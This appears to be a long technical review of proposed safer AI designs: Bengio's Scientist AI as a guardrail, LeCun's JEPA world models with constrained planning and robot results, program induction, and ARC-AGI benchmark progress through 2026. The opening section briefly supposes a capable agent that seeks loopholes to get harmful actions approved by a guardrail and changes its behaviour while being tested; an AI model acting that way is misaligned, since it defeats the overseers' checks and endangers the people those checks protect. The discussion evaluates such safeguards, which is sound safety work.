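Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests. Researchers could train an existing language model further with the new objective and compare its safety and accuracy with other models. This would be quick, but the intended Predictor starts from scratch to avoid what language models absorb from human text. Researchers could also question a Predictor about "someone wrote X" and "X is true" to see whether it distinguishes them, and whether its answers stay the same when the questions are paraphrased or translated.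 Or they could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it could not prove the claim.

To show that the approach works at scale, researchers would need to train Predictors of increasing size and compare each with an ordinary language model trained with the same data and computation. Both would serve as guardrails against a capable agent that tries to get harmful actions approved. The researchers would count the harmful actions each guardrail approves and the harmless ones it blocks. Bengio's claim about computation would gain strong support if both counts fell as the Predictors grew and stayed below those of the language models.

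Researchers should also test the Predictor on questions that its training data can't settle. For example, they could simulate planets under a gravitational force that weakens faster than Newton's law predicts beyond a certain distance, and train the Predictor only on planets within that distance. Many laws would fit those orbits, so the Predictor should spread its probabilities for a more distant planet over many positions. If it were nearly certain of one position, it would fail the test, even if it predicted the closer planets well.

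Such experiments could show that the guardrail is better than its rivals, but they would provide little evidence about the rarest harms. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most one approved action in a million is harmful would require about three million approved actions without harm. An agent looking for loopholes may also change its behaviour while those actions accumulate.

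## World models that predict outcomes and plan under constraints

Scientist AI would only answer questions, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to build a machine that acts. He thinks the way it chooses its actions can make it safe. It would predict the outcome of each possible course of action, then choose one that it predicts will reach the goal without breaking fixed constraints. LeCun worked on this at Meta until late 2025, when he left to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Fortune (2025) quotes his aim of building systems that understand the physical world and can plan complex sequences of actions.

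### The case against one token at a time

A language model writes one token after another, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at MIT, pictures all possible texts as a tree in which the correct answers form a small subtree. If each token has a probability e of leaving that subtree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

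P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

The same formula applies to an agent that must get every step right. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign would help.

By September 2025, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, had added the words "assuming independence of errors". But the formula can fail for a different reason. Let e_t be the chance that token t leaves the subtree when every earlier token was right. Then

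P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, however the errors depend on one another. Exponential decay follows only if the e_t stay, on average, above some fixed level.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that they vary enormously, because most tokens are easy and a few decide whether the answer is right. With k key tokens, it replaces the formula by

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

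Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, while each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The answer is then right 81 per cent of the time. If every token had a 1 per cent error rate, the answer would almost never be right. But a longer argument probably has more key tokens, so accuracy may still fall with length, only more slowly.

The other reply is that models correct themselves. In LeCun's tree, an answer that leaves the subtree of correct answers can never return, but people would accept an answer in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. If a model catches a share c of its mistakes before it finishes, the effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). Catching 99 per cent of them allows answers a hundred times as long at the same reliability, though the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.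 An outside checker that rejects every invalid step works even better, as it did for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Uncaught mistakes can also cause others. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model that produces one wrong token bases every later token on corrupted text. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate without earlier errors and c here measures how much those errors matter. With c = 0.05, step 50 fails about eleven times as often as step 1, but the paper includes no measurement of c.

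LeCun's formula is therefore a fair warning about long, unchecked answers, and agents do fail more often on longer tasks, but the formula doesn't prove that the problem is unfixable. LeCun has not changed his mind, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considers language models a dead end.

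### Forecasting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun's alternative starts with an encoder, a network that turns an observation x, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers s that describes the state of the scene. A predictor then forecasts the next state from the current one and an action a:

s_t = Enc(x_t), ŝ_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

This is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to forecast every pixel, including details nobody can predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A JEPA can leave such details out of the state, much as an astronomer predicts a planet's orbit from its position and velocity, ignoring its colour.

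LeCun describes training in terms of energy, a number that should be low when two things fit together and high when they don't. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to sum to one. Here the energy is the distance between the forecast ŝ_{t+1} and the state that the encoder computes once the next frame arrives. Training lowers this distance.

Training can end in collapse, where the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame. The predictor is then always right and the energy is always zero, but the state contains no information.

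V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, avoids this collapse by using two encoders. Training hides patches of a video from the main encoder, and the predictor learns to predict their encoded versions. The correct answers come from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights. Gradient descent cannot adjust this second encoder directly, so it cannot simply make the answers constant. The method works in practice, but LeCun says of this family of methods that "we don't completely understand why".

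Another method, VICReg, penalises the encoder when any of its output numbers barely varies between inputs or when several carry the same information. This discourages constant outputs, but varied outputs may still omit something important. LeCun points out that researchers have no lower bound on how much information a state contains. Nobody can therefore certify that the encoder has kept the information a safety constraint depends on.

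### Choosing actions by search

To act, the system searches for the sequence of H actions with the lowest total cost,

F(a₁, …, a_H) = T(ŝ_H) + G(ŝ₁) + … + G(ŝ_H).

This is also an energy, but now the network weights stay fixed and the actions vary. The task cost T measures how far the final forecast state is from the goal. The constraint cost G, which LeCun calls a guardrail, is zero for acceptable states and positive for others. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a later version of the lecture, applies G to the whole forecast so that a plan can't pass through a forbidden state on its way to a good one. Engineers have long controlled machines this way, usually with equations instead of a learned predictor, and call the method model-predictive control.

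V-JEPA 2 plans by drawing 800 random action sequences, forecasting the result of each, keeping the best and drawing new sequences close to those. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. The new picture matters because the predictor uses its own forecasts as input when it predicts several steps ahead, and Assran and colleagues report that its errors accumulate. LeCun criticises language models for the same weakness.

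For a chatbot, LeCun would search for an abstract representation of the answer that minimizes cost functions for factuality, toxicity and style. According to the slide, "Costs minimization gives guarantees". But an ordinary language model would then turn the representation into words, one token at a time, and the search does not cover this step.

### An arm that must stay 10 centimetres away

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a cup and stay at least 10 cm from a person beside the table. The most direct route passes closer than that, so the shortest route that satisfies the constraint has a predicted clearance of exactly 10 cm. If the predictor overestimates the clearance by 12 cm, the true clearance is 10 − 12 = −2 cm, and the arm hits the person. This happens even though the search worked perfectly, because the search checks the constraint only in predicted states.

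What the method can guarantee is

true clearance ≥ forecast clearance − largest forecast error.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 12 cm, they can require a forecast clearance of 22 cm, and the arm will stay at least 10 cm away. The larger clearance makes the arm less useful, because it may be unable to reach the cup. The engineers also need to justify the 12 cm figure. Guaranteed Safe AI would base it on a world model that experts can audit, but nobody can determine an error bound by inspecting a predictor's millions of weights.

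Testing the predictor on random plans would underestimate its error on the plans the search chooses. V-JEPA 2 examines about 8,000 plans for each action. If the forecast is at least 12 cm too optimistic for one plan in a thousand, it will be that wrong for about eight of them. A plan that passes dangerously close to an obstacle but appears safe is also likely to be short, so the search tends to choose it. Conformal prediction has the same problem, because the plans the search selects are not exchangeable with those used for calibration.

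The controller can choose a plan even when the model predicts that it will violate the constraint. F adds the task and constraint costs, so a plan that lowers task cost by 5 units and raises constraint cost from 0 to 3 has a lower total than the plan that satisfies the constraint. An easy fix is for the controller to discard every plan with a positive constraint cost and stop if none remains.

Calculating G in the first place is harder. V-JEPA 2 represents each frame with 360,448 numbers, none of which is labelled as the distance to a person. Another learned network would probably have to extract that distance, and it would make errors of its own. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that nearly every module in LeCun's design is a trained network, except the one that proposes actions and the fixed part of the cost. The encoder may also learn to leave out details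 like an unpredictable hand movement.

Replanning after each action improves task performance more than safety. In one test described by Assran and colleagues, the right move was 10 cm, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm. The arm still came within 4 cm of its target in every reaching test because it could correct its position on later moves. But correcting after a collision is too late, and one action can move the gripper up to about 13 cm. V-JEPA 2 also takes 16 seconds to choose each action, long enough for a person to move into the arm's path.

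One improvement would be to forecast a range of outcomes and plan for the worst of them, as LeCun's slides suggest. V-JEPA's predictor gives only a single forecast, but *VJEPA* (2026), a variational version, learns a probability distribution over future states. The guarantee would then depend on how often the actual outcome falls inside the forecast range. For the arm, a laser scanner that cuts the power when anything comes too close would be simpler, and it would work whatever the forecast.

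LeCun describes these systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". That is true of the outcomes they predict, since anyone can inspect the constraint and confirm that a plan's predicted outcome meets it. He is more cautious about what happens in the real world. His 2023 and 2025 slides both list "planning with inaccurate world models" as an unsolved problem, and in 2023 he expected trial and error in sandboxed tests to solve the alignment problem.

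### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data and compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. The figures are success rates, as percentages of 20 attempts.

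| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

Planning in the abstract state also beat planning with Cosmos, a video generator, which took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. These were good results for so little robot data. But by the rule of three, even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand until one worked, and gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages for picking and placing.

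The largest successor is RoboJEPA, from Meta and several Canadian institutions. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of up to eight billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the robot only a picture of the final result. For context, they also ran π0-FAST and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The success rates, in per cent, were:

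| Task | RoboJEPA (8 billion) | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67 | 22 | 5 |
| Lift an object | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 27 | 40 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, since the models differ in their training and in how they receive the goal. They suspect that the other two did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. RoboJEPA avoids that problem because it takes its goals as pictures, but it was half as successful as π0.5 on the hardest task.

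More important for a guarantee is how the forecast error shrinks with computation C. Zholus and colleagues found that it follows

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. On real robot video E is about 0.2, and the largest models are already close to it. Longer practice forecasts lowered this floor, and more varied data might lower it further, but a bigger predictor alone would not remove it. The error is also a distance between abstract states, so nobody can convert it directly into centimetres of clearance.

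Changing the state and the energy has brought larger gains. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises the state by objects and reports 86.1 per cent success at planning for a robot arm, against 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of V-JEPA 2. This might also make it easier to write a constraint on the distance between two objects. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaced the plain distance to the goal with a learned energy, and a real arm completed 85 of 100 attempts instead of 60. With typed instructions it completed 94. It then finished 11 of 15 chains of four instructions, close to the 11.7 expected from LeCun's formula if each instruction succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

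Hybrids have had mixed results. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA world model to a model that maps images and instructions directly to movements. It scored 97.2 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, about the same as the best ordinary method in the comparison, which scored 97.1. But on four real tasks in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), VLA-JEPA averaged 8.8 per cent, against 61.4 for π0.5. That paper proposes a rival method, which scored 75.1, so its researchers had less incentive to get the best results from VLA-JEPA.

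All these figures measure task completion, not how often an arm came too close to something. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA plan using only the distance to the goal, with no constraint cost, so the part of LeCun's design that is supposed to make it safe played no role in their results. A direct test would give the planner a forbidden zone, measure the arm's true position with separate sensors, and count how often the arm entered the zone when the model had predicted it would stay out.

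AMI has the money to run such tests. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. In a press release quoted in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, AMI promises systems that are "controllable and safe". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now AMI's vice president for world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans.

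## Systems that learn programs instead of network weights

Nobody can read the weights of a predictor like V-JEPA 2 and work out where its forecasts will go wrong. Programs are easier to read, and some researchers want machines to learn programs instead. In program induction, a system receives a few examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that reproduces them, preferably a short one. Given 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, it might return

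f(x) = x + x.

Anyone can read this program, and a trusted checker can confirm a proof about its behavior on every whole number. A network trained on the same three examples might output 7.98 for 4 and be far off for 4,000.

### Many programs fit the same examples

The examples also fit

f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every number c, because the extra term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 the formula gives 8 + 6c, so with a suitable c the answer can be any number at all. A fourth example, 4 → 8, rules out every c except zero, but a term with the further factor (x − 4) then causes the same trouble.

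A proof does not help to choose between these programs. Suppose the user wants the output to be even for every whole number. The doubling program has this property, but so does every rival in which c is a whole number, because one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. A checker would therefore accept a proof for each of them. To prove that a program is the intended one, somebody has to write down what the program should do, and a user who can write "double it" does not need the examples.

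When people do have a full specification, searching for a program and proving it correct work well together. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) explains a method that alternates between the two. Take again the function that returns the larger of a and b. The search starts with one test input, say a = 3 and b = 1, and finds that "return a" handles it. A solver for logical formulas then looks for a counterexample among all possible inputs and finds a = 1, b = 2. "Return a" and "return b" each fail one of these two tests, so the search moves on to "return b if a < b, and a otherwise". The solver then shows that no counterexample exists. Although the search used only two test inputs, the program is correct for every input because the solver checked it against the specification.

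### Why short programs

When they have only examples to learn from, most systems favor the shortest program that fits, as Scientist AI would do with theories. This is partly justified because there are few short programs, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck.

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have a length of at most n bits. Assume that the m examples are independent draws from a data distribution, and call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs. A given bad program fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of the short bad programs fits them all is therefore below 2ⁿ⁺¹ · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, every program of at most n bits that fits all the examples has

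error rate ≤ ((n + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 1987 under the title *Occam's Razor*. For a program of 100 bits that fits 10,000 examples, it gives an error rate of at most 0.73 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, without any separate test. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each counts as a program of 16 billion bits, and would need more than 11 billion examples before the bound fell below 100 per cent. (Testing the network on fresh data gives a useful bound far more cheaply.)

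Like other bounds of this kind, this one is weak under distribution shift. It is also useless for the doubling problem, where m is 3 and the formula limits the error rate only to about 2,400 per cent, when no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. With so few examples, choosing the shortest program assumes that the rule behind them is simple. That is a reasonable assumption for a puzzle, but much less reasonable for tax law or the side effects of a drug.

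### Handwriting, and a growing library

The practical obstacle is searching for the right program. Fitzgerald notes that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size. With 20 instructions to choose from at each step, there are about 10¹³ programs of ten steps and 10²⁶ of twenty.

Researchers have kept the search manageable by building in knowledge of the task. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described a system that learned a new handwritten character from a single picture. It represented each character as a small program for drawing it, which specified the strokes, their parts and how they join. It had already learned from 30 alphabets what strokes usually look like. When it had to find a new character among 20 pictures drawn by somebody else, it was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent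 for a deep network designed for such comparisons. Human judges could hardly tell the new examples it drew of a character from people's drawings. The system needed little data, but the researchers had supplied the idea that characters consist of pen strokes.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, learned some of that knowledge itself. It alternated between searching for programs that solve a set of problems, adding code that recurs in the solutions to a library, and training a neural network to predict which library routines a new problem needs. Suppose a solution uses the same five-step routine twice. With 20 instructions available, there are about ten trillion programs of ten steps. Once the routine is added to the library as a 21st instruction, the solution takes only two steps, and there are 441 programs of that length.

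DreamCoder found a program for sorting lists within ten minutes this way. The program has 32 function calls when written in the original instructions, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find it. On a set of text-editing problems, the share DreamCoder solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7 to 79.6 per cent as the library grew. The library also changes which programs count as short, so the system's bias towards short programs gradually adapts to the kind of problem it has been given.

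### Marcus's case for symbols

DreamCoder is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has urged this combination for years, most prominently in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argues that a symbolic rule such as x = y + 2 works for every y, even values unlike any seen before, while networks do well on inputs that resemble their training data but often do poorly on those that don't. His main evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He conceded that symbolic systems are poor at recognising images and speech, which is why he wanted hybrids.

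The essay also suggested that larger networks might already be bringing diminishing returns, which has not held up. Its example of a language model was GPT-3, which concluded that someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice will die. Four years later, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The essay's argument about symbols has held up better.

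### A test made of unfamiliar rules

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't have. His test, ARC-AGI, therefore uses puzzles that each have their own rule. Case and Danger describe the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement.

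Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine two or more rules, and the set excludes puzzles that brute force can solve. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. Scoring compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so aimless exploration lowers the score. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48 per cent.

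Both tests were almost impossible for AI systems when they appeared. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and treats any score below 5 per cent as noise. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that frontier systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. The table shows the leading models' scores since then, in per cent.

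| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | 0.4 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.8 | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

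In the standard setup, as ARC Prize defines it, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and uses the developer's own tools for managing long sessions. The standard figures for November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had put Fable 5.2 at 79 per cent when it came out. Fable's 97.7 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but gives the adapted figures for other models.

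Smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize runs a contest in which programs must work offline on modest hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen won.

These results refute the claim that present methods cannot learn new rules, at least for rules of this kind, because the systems are large networks trained by gradient descent and they work out the rules of games they have never seen. Only the individual games are secret, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones, and the resulting skill would be open to Chollet's objection. OpenAI has not said enough about how it trained Astra to rule this out. Even so, the model would still have to work out the rules of a new game while playing it, because practice on other games would not supply them.

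### Programs written by networks

The networks' approach to a new puzzle often resembles program induction. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the "refinement loop" as the main theme of 2025. In this loop, a system writes a candidate solution, tests it on the examples and uses the result to write a better one.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that works in this way. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system scored 87.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It does not train on the test games,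 so it stores whatever it learns about a game in text and code rather than in the model's weights.

GPT-6 Astra behaves similarly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model condensed each game into notes written in a kind of shorthand algebra for objects, positions and rules. In a separate experiment, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

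Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. He has a point, since explicit rules evidently help. But he had expected that engineers would need to add the symbols, and here a trained network produces them itself. This resembles DreamCoder with a much more capable network guiding the search.

Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, searches for solutions without a neural network. It evolves candidate programs, favouring those that are short and make few errors. It solved 13.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at a cost of 0.0035 cents each. Combined with the network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5 per cent on the contest leaderboard. The network had won with 24 per cent, but on a different set of puzzles. Adding explicit search to a network therefore helps somewhat and costs almost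 nothing, but most of the progress since 2025 has come from better networks.

### Why a perfect score is not a guarantee

By the rule of three, a score of 100 per cent on a test does not rule out some failures, and the result covers only levels like those tested. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended rules and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player can also learn from its mistakes in a game, where a bad move loses a few points, but an agent that explores a hospital's computer system by trial and error may do harm before it has worked out the rules.

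The scores also depend heavily on how people run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when it has to rely on its own notes. For GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, ARC Prize reports 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off, 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning and 62.7 per cent with the maximum. Switching on a little reasoning therefore halved the score, which users would be unlikely to expect. Marcus calls the robustness of Astra's symbolic models "THE key question", and these figures suggest that it was limited even within the test.

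The systems with the highest scores lose some of the readability that was supposed to be the main advantage of programs. In the adapted setup, Astra carries over between moves a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see, so its notes can be clear and still leave out something that affects its next move.

A learned program is probably most useful when separated from the system that found it. Suppose an AI system studies a hospital's prescriptions for a drug and returns the rule "10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but never more than 500". A pharmacist can read the rule and correct it. Once she approves it, the rule serves as a specification, and a checker can confirm that the dispensing software never exceeds 500 milligrams. None of this requires trusting the AI system that proposed the rule. However, if the records include no patients with kidney disease, they fit this rule and also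 one that halves the dose for such patients. A careful pharmacist would notice the omission, but proving that the software follows the rule would not reveal it.

This works only when the program is short enough to read and its inputs are already symbols, such as a weight in kilograms. ARC's puzzles are grids of coloured squares, but a program that reasons about pedestrians would depend on a neural network to find them in camera images.

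### Ndea's alternative to gradient descent

Chollet is working on a more radical version of the idea. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started a laboratory called Ndea, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Its first stated goal was to merge deep learning with program synthesis. By April 2026, Ndea was describing its work as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on a method called symbolic descent. The aim is to replace the network with the most concise symbolic model that explains the data, according to Summify's summary of an interview with Chollet.

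Such a model needs a new training method, because gradient descent relies on small changes to the weights having small effects on the loss. But changing one character can turn a nearly correct program into one that doesn't run, and a program that gets 90 per cent of the examples right may have nothing in common with the one that gets them all right. DreamCoder and AlexNot use search instead, which becomes slow as programs grow. If symbolic descent could find programs of a few thousand lines as dependably as gradient descent finds weights, people could inspect far more of what machines learn.

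Ndea had published no test results for the method by early December 2026. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 will be less impressive now that contest entries solve nine in ten of its puzzles offline, but Ndea could still show that its programs are shorter, take less computation to find, or are more reliable when the rules change. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.
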